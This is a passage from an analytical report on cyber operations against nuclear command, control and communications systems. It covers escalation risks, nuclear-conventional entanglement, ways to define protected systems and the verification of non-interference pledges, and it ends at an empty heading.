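On this account, discovering an intrusion can sometimes reduce the danger of war. A government that learns it is weaker than it thought has a reason to compromise, and the cautious behaviour of the vulnerable teams is consistent with that. But leaders who cannot bear to lose their deterrent might launch instead. Repairing the network still leaves some danger, because the target now knows that its rival was willing to break in.

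The danger also varies between pairs of countries. Gartzke and Lindsay think it is greatest when a strong cyber power faces a weak one with nuclear weapons, as the United States faces North Korea. They also consider the United States and China a dangerous pair, but the United States and Russia less so, because both have better defences and larger arsenals. Most of the proposed norms would bind some combination of the United States, Russia and China. Crawford's code is the main one that would also cover North Korea.

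One objection to the bargaining argument is that no government could disable a rival's nuclear command so thoroughly. Acton considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, since all nuclear-armed states probably have several command systems that can partly replace one another, and could find other ways to send an order if they had enough time. He thinks a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button". But a pause could still help a government that plans to destroy the missiles on the ground. The argument also requires only that leaders believe the operation will work, and many players in the wargame believed this very readily.

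### How a spy can look like an attacker

Acton is more concerned with the government that discovers an intrusion. He fears inadvertent escalation, in which a state moves closer to using nuclear weapons because of an act that the state responsible did not expect anyone to see as a nuclear threat. Espionage can have this effect because it is hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack.

A state that found an intruder in its nuclear command network would have reasons to worry even if it was sure the intruder was only spying. The stolen information might help the spy's government find and destroy the state's missiles. The discovery would also prove that some of the state's defences had failed, whereas a government that hides its missiles from satellites rarely learns whether the camouflage has worked.

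The victim's fears would depend on which country it was. China or Russia might suspect that American hackers were preparing to block its retaliation. It could respond by threatening nuclear use, dispersing its mobile missiles or, in the extreme case, launching some of its weapons before it lost control of them. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive an attack. But if it found an intruder in its early-warning system, it might think Russia was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning".

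A government could reach the same false conclusion even if its rival had not targeted its nuclear systems. Malware aimed at a conventional network might spread to a nuclear one, particularly where the two share equipment, or a third country might have broken in. A government that thought its rival's hackers were highly skilled might even suspect an attack without any evidence, assuming that they would leave no trace. Such a suspicion would be hard to dispel because no event would clearly disprove it, whereas a false warning of incoming missiles is disproved when the missiles fail to arrive.

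Better forensic tools would help only partly. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) point out in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that a government might also escalate because it had understood the intrusion correctly. If it found that its rival was preparing a cyberattack with severe consequences, it might strike first.

### Why the same discovery matters more in a crisis

Much depends on what the victim already believes when it finds the intruder. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government is 1.5 times as likely to discover a foothold in its network if its rival is preparing an attack as if it is not. The ratio is low because rivals spy on each other all the time, so a foothold is only weak evidence of an attack. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, the discovery multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5:

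| | Probability of attack before the discovery | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 2% | 2 to 98 | 3 to 98 | about 3% |
| Crisis | 20% | 20 to 80 | 30 to 80 | about 27% |

The evidence is equally strong in both cases. But if the government had decided to disperse its missiles once the probability of attack passed 25 percent, the discovery would make it do so only in the crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that the effects of cyber conflict in general also depend on the situation, and that it becomes destabilising in an acute crisis, when leaders who already expect war may be tempted to use their cyber capabilities early.

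The example also shows a drawback of a successful norm. If governments mostly stayed out of one another's NC3, an intrusion would be stronger evidence of hostile plans. If the ratio rose from 1.5 to 5, discovering an intrusion in a crisis would raise the probability of attack from 20 percent to about 56 percent, and in peacetime from 2 percent to about 9 percent. The norm would therefore reduce the danger only if it made intrusions rare enough to outweigh the greater alarm caused by each discovery. This is a reason to combine a ban with some way of explaining an intrusion quickly.

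It is much harder to say how often leaders would misinterpret spying. According to Schneider's 2026 review, studies of past cyber operations, including those during conventional wars, have not found that these operations make crises more violent. Wargames and survey experiments have produced similar results. These findings are evidence against the idea that governments routinely overreact to hacking, but the victims of ordinary hacking rarely have to decide within minutes whether they are about to lose their nuclear deterrent.

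### What has happened so far

The best-documented false alarms had ordinary causes. The American warning failures of 1979 and 1980 are the usual examples of what bad data can do in a nuclear command system. A declassified official history cited by Gartzke and Lindsay attributes false launch warnings at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, to faulty computer components and loose circuits. On one occasion, someone mistakenly loaded a nuclear war training tape into a live system. NORAD's staff discovered the errors and recovered from them.

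These failures show that a warning system can display a convincing attack that is not happening. They suggest that an intruder might cause a false alarm deliberately, although Gartzke and Lindsay stress that turning this into a usable weapon would be very difficult. Staff caught these errors, which is encouraging, but an intruder could try to make the false data harder to check.

The loss of contact with 50 American missiles in 2010 was also caused by an equipment fault. Like the peacetime case in the table, it happened when an attack seemed very unlikely, so it is weak evidence of how officials would respond in a crisis.

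A closer parallel to the misattribution Acton fears dates from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, then a White House official, the government assumed that Baghdad was responsible. Acton reports that the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Officials had blamed the country they were about to fight because the timing made it the obvious suspect, although this was not an attack on nuclear command and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

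Of these cases, only Canopy Wing, the American programme for disrupting Soviet command, involved a deliberate effort against an opponent's nuclear command. The documents that revealed it allegedly came from a source in NATO, and the details remain sketchy. According to Lindsay, Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the programme said it sent "ice-cold shivers down our spines".

In the 1980s, Soviet and East German intelligence ran Project RYaN, a system for detecting signs that the West was about to launch a nuclear first strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes it as part of the Soviet response to a feared "decapitation" strike on the country's leadership. Plans to cut Soviet communications would have looked like confirmation to people who already feared such an attack.

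They may have read the plans correctly. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a temporary blackout made sense only as the opening of a massive strike, because on its own it would have achieved nothing important. Soviet forces would have restored their communications and expected an attack. Canopy Wing therefore shows that learning of such plans can frighten a nuclear-armed alliance, but it is not a case of a victim mistaking espionage for an attack. Neither Lindsay's account nor his article with Gartzke reports that the discovery led to a nuclear alert.

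None of these incidents shows a cyber operation against NC3 causing a nuclear alert, and Schneider's 2026 review includes no case that does. This is somewhat reassuring, because governments have long spied on one another's networks. But a government that found an intruder in its nuclear command system would probably keep it secret, as would the intruder, so the public record can rule out only incidents too large to hide.

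### How much risk intrusion adds

To compare the dangers systematically, Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear war. Three involve malfunctions or unauthorised acts. Another three could arise from rational calculation, though two of these need extra assumptions. The other 15 depend on confusion, misperception or poor judgement.

He rates only four of the 21 as plausible and considers all of them very unlikely. He thinks the most dangerous is the one in the bargaining argument, where an intruder has a secret advantage, because clear thinking would not prevent it. In most of the others, leaders who calmly weighed the costs would probably see reasons to avoid escalation. He also asks why a government that had lost confidence in its command network would become more aggressive, since its doubts could just as well persuade it to back down.

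Schneider does not expect cyber operations to have "Armageddon effects" either, and thinks much depends on how a country builds its network. If everything passes through a few central hubs, an attacker can be more confident of disabling the whole system and may be more tempted to strike first. A network with many separate routes is harder to disable, but it is more complicated, which leaves more room for accidents and misunderstandings.

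She is most worried about operations that corrupt data. An attacker that can make a warning centre's staff distrust what they see does not have to destroy the centre. This is especially dangerous if the government, fearing hackers, has already put its forces on alert or delegated launch authority, as some of the vulnerable teams did in the wargame. Even a small fault might then lead to a launch that no leader intended.

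The evidence suggests that intrusion adds a small risk of nuclear war in peacetime and a larger one in a severe crisis. The evidence that intruders become overconfident is stronger than the evidence that victims panic, although the possibility of panic has hardly been tested. This weakens one part of NTI's case for banning espionage but strengthens a different argument for the ban, that spying can give a state the confidence Danzig feared.

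Approval by a head of government could stop a cyber unit from entering a nuclear network by mistake, but it looks less protective given that the players in the wargame were acting as heads of state and ministers when they chose to use the exploit. Leaders would need advisers willing to tell them how often such operations fail.

Schneider and colleagues suggest that governments can also make an intruder less confident by making their own networks more resilient, with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes for an order. Uncertainty restrained many of their players, so an attacker that doubted its exploit would work might not use it. A government can build such a network without any agreement with other states. But the rival has to know that the network is resilient, so the government would need to disclose enough about its backups to be believed without revealing where they are.

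## Can nuclear command systems be told apart from other military networks?

A government that promises to stay out of a rival's NC3 has to tell its own hackers which networks to avoid. This is easy for a bunker used only to send launch orders, but much harder for a satellite that detects nuclear missiles and also helps to shoot down conventional ones.

### How a conventional war reaches nuclear systems

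The argument that entanglement is dangerous starts from equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Acton, Li and Zhao write in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* that the United States openly acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars can warn of a nuclear strike and trigger defences against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space. China has revealed less about its system. Acton (2019) adds in *For Better or for Worse* that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American network with fewer backups, so losing a shared system matters more.

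When nuclear and conventional forces share a system, an enemy has an ordinary military reason to attack it. China or Russia might disable American warning satellites so that their conventional missiles could get through regional defences. The United States might attack Russian radars to protect its own satellites. Acton calls such operations "incidental attacks", because the attacker wants to win a conventional war and damages the nuclear system as a side effect.

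The victim may mistake such an attack, like an intrusion, for preparation for a nuclear strike. Even if Washington avoided that mistake, it might worry about its plans for damage limitation, which need sophisticated sensors and communications to find mobile missiles. If it was losing those sensors and communications, it might decide to act while it still could. Acton and colleagues call this the "damage-limitation window". A hotline would do little to reduce this risk, because American leaders could escalate even if they understood the enemy's intentions perfectly.

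Recent wars show that states do attack early-warning systems for conventional military reasons. In 2026 Iran concentrated on early-warning systems at American bases before it turned to aircraft and buildings, according to an Associated Press analysis, *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (ABC News, 2026). Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, considered the choice of targets deliberate, according to *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026). Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to fear an Iranian nuclear attack.

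In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk and damaged at least one antenna (Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*). American and Ukrainian officials disagreed about whether Russia was using the radars in the war. An American official told the Washington Post that the sites had played no part in it, and that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was the target. A Ukrainian official said Russia used them to monitor Ukrainian military activities (quoted in *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations*).

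The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* pointed out that the Armavir attack could meet the conditions for nuclear retaliation Russia published in 2020, but Russia did not retaliate that way. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought spare coverage had probably limited the harm to Russia's warning system. The case suggests a victim will not automatically assume the worst, although Moscow might have judged the same damage differently during a war with the United States.

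Some analysts think Acton overstates the danger. In *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems*, Afina, Inverarity and Unal (2020) object that his scenarios assume states with an escalatory posture, whereas "escalation is a choice". In *Unraveling Entanglement*, a RAND study for the US Air Force command that runs its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, Snyder and Blanc consider the risks manageable. They found that American nuclear and conventional command systems were never fully separate, even in the Cold War. But they concede that conventional weapons can now threaten systems they once could not reach.

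The history of nuclear command systems is reassuring about entanglement, but it also suggests that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) will be hard to define. During the Cold War, the United States regarded any system that could control nuclear forces as available for that purpose. If that is still true, even the United States cannot say exactly which networks would carry a launch order in an emergency.

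### One radar in a conventional war

The radar at RAF Fylingdales in England illustrates the problem. A 2011 US Strategic Command document, examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), gives the radar two missions of equal rank: warning of ballistic missile attack on North America and supplying tracking data to missile defences. In 2019 Acton thought it was the only radar in the American ballistic missile warning network likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles.

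In a conventional war between NATO and Russia, Fylingdales might track Russian conventional missiles and help to shoot them down. A pledge that covered the radar would forbid Russia to disrupt it by cyber means and, in the strictest version, even to read its data. Russian commanders would have a strong reason to break the pledge. They could also keep it and bomb the radar, which a cyber pledge does not forbid. A cyberattack might blind the radar for an hour, but a missile could leave a gap in American nuclear warning for months. A pledge that covers shared sensors in wartime therefore needs to restrict physical attack as well, as the proposed satellite pledge might.

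A pledge that excluded the radar would leave Russia free to disable it. The United States would then lose part of its nuclear warning during a war, and would have to judge whether Russia had disabled the radar only because of its conventional missiles. The pledge would protect only systems with no conventional role, which an enemy fighting a conventional war has the least reason to attack. It could still discourage preparations for counterforce and peacetime spying on those systems, but it would do almost nothing to prevent incidental attacks.

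NTI's pledge would cover the radar at Fylingdales, but perhaps not in wartime, when Russia would have a reason to attack it.

A rule might cover only part of a shared system, such as the one that relies on missile-warning satellites. According to Hayes, these satellites send data both to the centres that warn of an attack on the United States and to regional commanders, whose warning systems are largely autonomous. Regional warning has to be fast because short-range missiles arrive quickly, so it can tolerate more false alarms, while strategic warning has to be nearly free of error. A rule could protect the satellites and the strategic centres but not the regional ones. However, each side would need to know where the other's networks divided, and might not believe what the other told it.

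Any such boundary would also need regular revision. Acton expected Russian warning satellites, and possibly Chinese ones, to acquire a conventional role if the United States deployed long-range conventional gliders, because ground-based warning radars would mostly fail to detect them. A satellite used only for nuclear warning when the parties signed an agreement could become a tempting target in a conventional war a few years later.

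### Networks that armed forces do not own

Commercial systems extend the boundary beyond military networks. Cloud services, satellites, communications networks and subsea cables are now central to the resilience of military command, according to RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, which summarises its September 2026 study of non-nuclear command. NC3 has similar dependencies. Dunnmon counts the civilian power grid among the infrastructure that supports American nuclear forces (in Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2017, *Project on Nuclear Issues*).

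RAND warns that this dependence complicates attribution, accountability and crisis management. A company may discover an intrusion before the armed forces do, and may not know that a military customer relies on the service. RAND recommends that governments work with industry to identify these dependencies, build redundancy across providers and prepare joint responses to incidents. A government that has not identified its dependencies could not tell a rival which commercial systems to avoid, even if it wanted to.

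No major power is likely to accept a pledge that covers everything NC3 depends on. A narrower pledge could cover only the equipment that nuclear forces cannot do without, while each government built backups for the rest. Snyder and Blanc point out that relying on backups has a drawback, because an enemy has less reason to leave a system alone if it thinks the loss of that system will not matter much.

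### What the law already protects

The law of armed conflict distinguishes civilian objects from military ones, so it does not provide the distinction between nuclear and conventional systems that a norm for NC3 needs. A radar that serves only armed forces can be a lawful target in war whether it detects nuclear or conventional missiles.

Systems with civilian users receive some legal protection. Chatham House's *Legal Implications of Attacking Dual-use C3 Systems* discusses navigation satellites, which guide weapons and also provide timing for civilian infrastructure. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may strike such an object only if the strike offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with that advantage. States must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian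 objects under their control from the effects of attacks, which is arguably a reason not to run military traffic through civilian networks.

The *Tallinn Manual* of 2013 is a non-binding study of how the law applies to cyber operations. Afina and colleagues report that it treats any object with both civilian and military uses, including a computer network, as a military objective. On that reading, a commercial satellite that carries military messages is open to attack. Under a norm for NC3, carrying nuclear messages would instead put the satellite off limits.

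The law of armed conflict also applies only in an armed conflict, and Chatham House notes that states may disagree about whether a cyber operation has started one. A low-impact operation may not legally count as an "attack". Existing law is therefore least useful against quiet intrusions before a war, the kind most of the proposed pledges address.

### Four ways to draw the line

Governments could list the protected systems by name, define them by function, or forbid certain effects regardless of which system an intruder enters. They could also separate nuclear from conventional equipment, which would make any of these rules easier to apply.

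| Approach | Main cost | Secrets revealed | Incentive to hide conventional assets under nuclear protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of named systems | Anything left off looks like fair game, and the list needs updating | Many for hidden command posts and links, few for well-known sensors | Strong, since listed systems can take on conventional work |
| Definition by function | Outsiders must guess what a network is for | Few at first, more if a victim has to prove its case | Strongest, since a state can claim that almost any network is nuclear |
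| Rule on effects | Attackers cannot reliably predict the effects, and espionage remains allowed | Few until an attack, when the victim must show what it lost | Weak, since conventional functions gain no protection of their own |
| Physical separation | New equipment and more attacks on conventional systems | Which systems are nuclear | Moderate, since secret conventional use is hard to rule out |

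The rule on effects looks the most attractive in theory. It would let Russia interfere with Fylingdales' support for missile defence as long as the radar could still warn of a nuclear attack. But Afina and colleagues consider the outcome of a cyberattack on a complex command system difficult, if not impossible, to predict entirely. Compliance would also depend on the victim's backups. The Ukrainian strike on Armavir might have complied with the rule, since Russia's warning system probably still worked, but it still alarmed Washington.

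The United States has begun to physically separate its nuclear and conventional satellite communications. *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space* (Wilson and Rumbaugh, 2023) explains that the current protected communications satellites serve both kinds of forces. Between 2017 and 2019, the Air Force split their replacements into two programmes, one for nuclear forces and one for conventional forces. The nuclear system is due to begin service in 2031. An Air Force study had projected that separation would raise life-cycle costs by 18 percent.

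Pentagon leaders repeatedly rejected the idea between 2010 and 2016. It went ahead largely because Congress reformed procurement to give the armed services more control over their own purchases. Wilson and Rumbaugh find no sign that senior leaders ever formally approved the change, even though it could affect the risk of nuclear war.

Putting nuclear and conventional functions on separate satellites could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. An enemy may hesitate to attack a shared satellite for fear of nuclear escalation, so separation makes an attack on the conventional satellite more likely but less likely to escalate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conventional war brings a 10 percent chance of an attack on a shared satellite, and that such an attack leads to nuclear use 20 percent of the time. The added risk of nuclear use is 2 percent. If separation raised the chance of attack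 to 30 percent but cut the chance of escalation to 5 percent, the risk would fall to 1.5 percent. If the chance of attack rose to 50 percent instead, the risk would be 2.5 percent.

Acton and colleagues think Beijing may want to keep its nuclear and conventional forces entangled because this helps to deter American attacks on its conventional missiles. They expect cost to be the main obstacle to separating them in Russia.

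Separation also works only if the enemy can recognise the nuclear satellite and believes that it carries only nuclear traffic. The strategist Elbridge Colby has called for "painting red" the United States' nuclear systems, meaning identifying them publicly. Snyder and Blanc answer that nobody could prove a system was purely nuclear without invasive and continuous inspection. This problem is less worrying for the new American satellites than for most equipment. The conventional satellites will carry data almost 20 times as fast as the nuclear ones and use different terminals, so the nuclear ones would be poorly suited to hiding much conventional traffic.

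Warning sensors are harder to separate. Radars and infrared satellites generally cannot detect whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear warhead, so if a state built two sets of sensors, one for nuclear and one for conventional missiles, both would track the same missiles.

The most workable definition is probably a short list of warning radars, warning satellites and top command posts whose nuclear role is already public. These would be protected even if they also served conventional forces. Listing the warning radar at Fylingdales, for example, would reveal almost nothing. A limit on the number of entries would discourage states from adding conventional systems, and states could add dedicated nuclear communications satellites as they entered service. Secret links and backup command posts would have to rely on a general promise not to interfere with any system that serves nuclear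 command, and it would be much easier to dispute what that promise covered.

Protecting these sensors would require each side to leave them alone in a conventional war, even while they helped to shoot down its missiles. China would probably find this harder to accept than the United States, because its conventional missiles would have to get past American defences that use the protected satellites. If the parties refused, they could limit the list to peacetime, but then it would no longer cover the attacks that make entanglement dangerous.

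## Can compliance be verified?

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. NTI describes it as the latest in a string of agreements that helped cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Governments accepted those limits partly because they could check the other side's compliance. Most of the checking relied on missiles being large and either stationary or slow-moving. Software has neither property, so verifying a promise to keep out of NC3 networks would require other methods.

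### How states checked each other's missiles

New START was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. The two countries exchanged data on their weapons, gave every missile and bomber its own identifier, and could each carry out 18 inspections a year. Each also monitored the other with national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's.

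Inspectors could check things that satellites could not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the earlier START treaty counted each launcher as carrying a set number of warheads, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on warheads but not the actual number. New START limited the warheads themselves, so inspectors had to visit the bases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one of Moscow's missiles, the SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so there was at least a physical difference to look for.

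Some checking continued after inspections stopped. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the State Department could still judge that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The department used national technical means to assess that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024.

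A few warheads above New START's limit of 1,550 would have made little military difference, so Washington could tolerate some uncertainty about the count. A pledge to stay out of NC3 has no such margin, because a single foothold in the right place could matter more than hundreds of ordinary intrusions.

### Why intrusions are harder to check

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, sort the verification methods used in past agreements into four kinds: locating weapons, counting them, measuring some property against an agreed threshold, and tracing sales. Locating and counting do not work for code, which anyone can copy without leaving a trace and store in several countries at once. A government that deleted a program in front of inspectors could keep another copy on a backup system, as Euronews (2024) points out. Tracing sales fails because civilian companies and armed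 forces buy the same equipment and software.

Searching a cyber unit's computers would not help much either. Insiders can hide data in storage that appears empty, and anything inspectors did find would be ambiguous. Security staff use attack software to test their own networks, so having it doesn't prove how a government means to use it. Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, adds that software is only one part of a cyber capability, along with skilled people, knowledge of weaknesses, infrastructure and an organisation to direct them. Inspectors who removed the software would leave the rest in place.

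Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds are the most promising of the four methods. Monitors outside a facility could measure its power supply, cooling, network capacity and number of maintenance staff, and so notice if a cyber unit was growing quickly. The security company Mandiant used signs of network expansion to support its conclusions about a Chinese army unit. But monitors could not tell from a unit's size whether it had broken into a nuclear command network.

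These problems apply to cyber arms control in general. Helene Pleil and colleagues reviewed published research and interviewed experts, and found that the main obstacles were rapid technological change, the lack of agreed definitions, the dual use of cyber tools and a lack of political will (summarised in ESMT Berlin, 2024). A non-interference pledge avoids part of the difficulty because it restricts targets rather than tools. The victim can also search for evidence of a violation without anyone's permission, because an intruder's software sits in the victim's own network, whereas an illegal missile sits on the violator's territory.

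A rule against any entry, such as NTI's pledge, is easier to verify than a rule against disruption alone, because a victim that finds an intruder's foothold has found a violation. Under the narrower rule, investigators would also have to judge the intruder's purpose. This is another argument for having the rule cover espionage.

A victim may take years to detect an intrusion. American agencies discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some organisations' systems for at least five years, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. But Mandiant reported in 2020 that intruders typically went unnoticed for only 56 days, down from 146 in its 2016 report. These figures cover only intrusions that were eventually found, mainly at ordinary organisations.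 NC3 networks are better guarded, though the intruders who reach them are presumably more skilled.

A victim that finds an intruder still has to establish who sent it. Attackers often work through machines in other countries and can plant clues that point to someone else. In August 2017, malware apparently meant to cause explosions at a Saudi petrochemical plant failed because of a programming mistake. Suspicion fell on Iran, a regional rival that investigators associated with earlier attacks. Three years later, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware. Benincasa distinguishes between tracing an operation technically, identifying the people behind it and holding a state politically responsible, and regards each as harder than the one before.

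A victim that is sure of its conclusion may still not want to publish the evidence. Borghard and Lonergan point out that a state that detects a violation has to convince the treaty's other members. To do that, it might have to show how it caught the intruder, who could then avoid the same sensors next time. If the evidence came from a spy inside the rival's cyber unit, publishing it could expose the spy. Governments face a similar choice with satellite intelligence, but hiding a missile base is harder than changing hacking methods.

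Inspections of NC3 would be worse, because the inspectors would learn where the network was weak, which the pledge is supposed to keep from them. Borghard and Lonergan note that such access could itself violate the agreement it was meant to enforce. They also warn against checking compliance by hacking the other side's networks, since that could look like the start of an attack.

That warning is less serious for a pledge limited to NC3. An intelligence service could look for violations by spying on a rival's cyber units, which the pledge would not protect, without entering its nuclear networks. This might alarm the rival, but it probably would not make the rival doubt its ability to retaliate.

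### What silence and accusations are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how far imperfect detection gets a government. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its partner is breaking the pledge. If the partner is cheating, the government detects this and correctly blames it 20 percent of the time in a given year. If the partner is complying, the government wrongly blames it 5 percent of the time, perhaps because of a technical fault or a third country's forged evidence. In 1,000 such cases, the results would be:

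| | Accusation | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cheats | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Partner complies | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

After a year without an accusation, the chance that the partner is cheating is 240/905, or about 27 percent. The government started at 30 percent, so it has learned very little. After an accusation, the chance is 60/95, or about 63 percent. The other 35 of the 95 accusations are false.

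If each year gave the government an independent chance of catching a cheat, the probability of cheating would fall to about 15 percent after five years without a detection and 7 percent after ten. But the years are unlikely to be independent. If an intruder is hiding where the government's sensors do not reach, searching the same places again will not find it, and the government will become more confident than it should.

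Better detection and better attribution improve different parts of the result:

| | Cheating caught | Compliant partner blamed | Chance of cheating after silence | Chance of cheating after an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 5% | 27% | 63% |
| Better detection | 50% | 5% | 18% | 81% |
| Fewer false accusations | 20% | 1% | 26% | 90% |

Better detection makes the absence of an accusation stronger evidence of compliance. Reducing false accusations adds almost nothing to that evidence, but it makes an accusation much easier to believe. A government deciding whether to end its own restraint, or to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, would care most about the last column.

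### What partial remedies can prove

No single measure would verify a pledge, but several could improve these odds:

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side monitors its own networks | An intruder is present | Who sent it, and whether there are others | Routine, but each government works alone |
| Notification of interference | The suspected state knows that the victim has noticed | Whether its answer is honest | Hotlines exist, with no known duty to report NC3 intrusions |
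| Joint forensic work | What the software does and whether the evidence is sound | Who ordered the operation | No public case between rivals for NC3 |
| Neutral attribution body | An outside judgement on the evidence it receives | Anything that states withhold | Proposed for cyber operations; comparable bodies inspect nuclear and chemical sites |
| Cryptographically sealed logs | Nobody has altered the records since they were made | Whether the records are complete | Known from computer security, untested between rival states |
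| Checks on doctrine and approval | What officials are supposed to do | Whether they do it | No agreed checks for NC3 |

Monitoring one's own networks is the most practical measure in the table, because it requires no agreement and governments have good reasons to do it anyway. It is also the only one that directly raises the chance of catching a cheat. That chance would vary widely across the systems a pledge might cover. A government can watch a command bunker closely, but it can't search every company that supplies parts for its missiles or every commercial network that carries its messages. NTI's pledge also protects suppliers, where compliance would be hardest to verify.

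Notification gives the other side a chance to explain or withdraw, as in the commitment that Perkovich and colleagues worked out for the United States and China. If the intrusion then stopped, the victim might take this as a sign it had blamed the right country, though an intruder working for someone else could also leave after learning it had been noticed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Washington and Moscow to agree beforehand how much technical detail such messages should contain. This would help because a warning without details is hard to answer, and officials in a crisis will not have time to decide which details are safe to share.

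Joint forensic work would go further. The victim could give the suspected state a copy of the malware, and experts from both countries could examine it together. They might agree that it was built for a different network and had spread by accident, or that the supposed attack was a hardware fault. But a guilty government would have a strong reason to obstruct the work, and an innocent one might hesitate to reveal what it knew about other countries' hackers.

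The closest Washington and Moscow have come to this kind of cooperation on warning systems is the Joint Data Exchange Center, which was planned for Moscow but never opened. American and Russian officers would have worked there together around the clock, sharing data on missile launches. Disputes over taxes and legal liability held up the project, as did Russian objections to American missile defence, and an attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed. Launch data are far less sensitive than the information an investigation of malware in NC3 would involve. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, whose experts wanted to revive the centre, suggests a virtual one instead, which would avoid some of these problems and could also cover cyber incidents.

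Several researchers have proposed a neutral body that would attribute cyber operations using evidence from the countries attacked. Reinhold and Reuter describe two existing models. The International Atomic Energy Agency can install cameras, seal equipment and take samples at nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work at chemical plants. Their inspectors collect much of the evidence themselves, whereas a cyber body would depend on what the victim chose to hand over, which for NC3 might be very little. Such a body would also probably be too slow for a crisis, although its findings could help other governments decide afterwards whom to believe.

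### Proving that a log is genuine

An accused government could also try to clear its name by sharing a log of its networks' outside connections. Suppose country B finds an intruder in its network and traces the connection to a machine in country D, which has no part in the dispute. B suspects its rival, country A. If A kept such a log for its military and intelligence networks, it could give B the entries for the period of the intrusion, and B could check them for contact with the machine in D. The log would need only the time of each connection, the network at the other end and the amount of data. It would not have to include any messages or identify individual computers.

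B would naturally suspect A of editing the log. Reinhold and Reuter describe a cryptographic solution from computer security, in which the system signs each new entry with a key that depends on the entries before it. If someone later changes an old entry, the signatures on everything after it no longer match. The system can also record a digital fingerprint of its own software, so an outsider can check whether anyone has changed how it collects data.

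This would show that nobody had rewritten the log, but the log could still be incomplete. A could have left out some of its networks, or used criminals or contractors whose computers were not part of the system. B could catch a careless omission if its own records showed a connection that was missing from A's. The log might reveal an unrelated operation against another country, which would make A reluctant to hand it over. The log would also have to go back far enough, since a one-year log could not show that A had nothing to do with an intrusion that began five years ago.

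In the earlier example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a compliant partner could use its log to disprove 80 percent of false accusations, but that a cheating partner could produce a convincing log half the time. The 35 false accusations would fall to 7 and the 60 correct ones to 30. About 81 percent of the remaining accusations would be correct, up from 63 percent, but the government would catch only 10 percent of cheats instead of 20. Logs would help most if B kept investigating after seeing a clean log instead of clearing the partner.

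*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), a doctoral thesis on technical measures for calming cyber conflicts and controlling cyber weapons, also explores how rival states might jointly reduce their stocks of software vulnerabilities. Benincasa favours a version without a treaty, in which governments tell manufacturers about more of the flaws they discover so that they can be fixed. Either approach could leave intruders with fewer ways into the commercial products that NC3 increasingly uses. But neither would show whether a government was keeping a pledge, since hackers can also get in through stolen passwords, badly configured systems or parts that have been tampered with.

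### Checking rules instead of networks

Some proposed norms restrict how governments make decisions. One would allow only a head of state or government to approve an operation against another state's NC3. No sensor could detect a violation, because an operation looks the same from outside no matter who approved it. The parties could instead compare their written doctrine, brief each other on the chain of approval, and ask to see how officers are taught the rule.

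These checks could show that a government had thought about the danger and given its officers clear instructions. They could also expose contradictions, such as a military manual that let a regional commander approve what the president was supposed to decide. But they would work only if the documents were genuine and current. The United States replaced its Obama-era approval rules for cyber operations in 2018, and a rival that still relied on the old ones would have been mistaken about who could authorise an attack. The parties would therefore need to report changes, as the parties to New START did when they moved or retired weapons.

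Checks on approval procedures may still be worth having, because they reveal nothing about how NC3 networks are built. A government could explain who has to sign an order without saying where its command posts are or how it protects them.

### How much detection is enough

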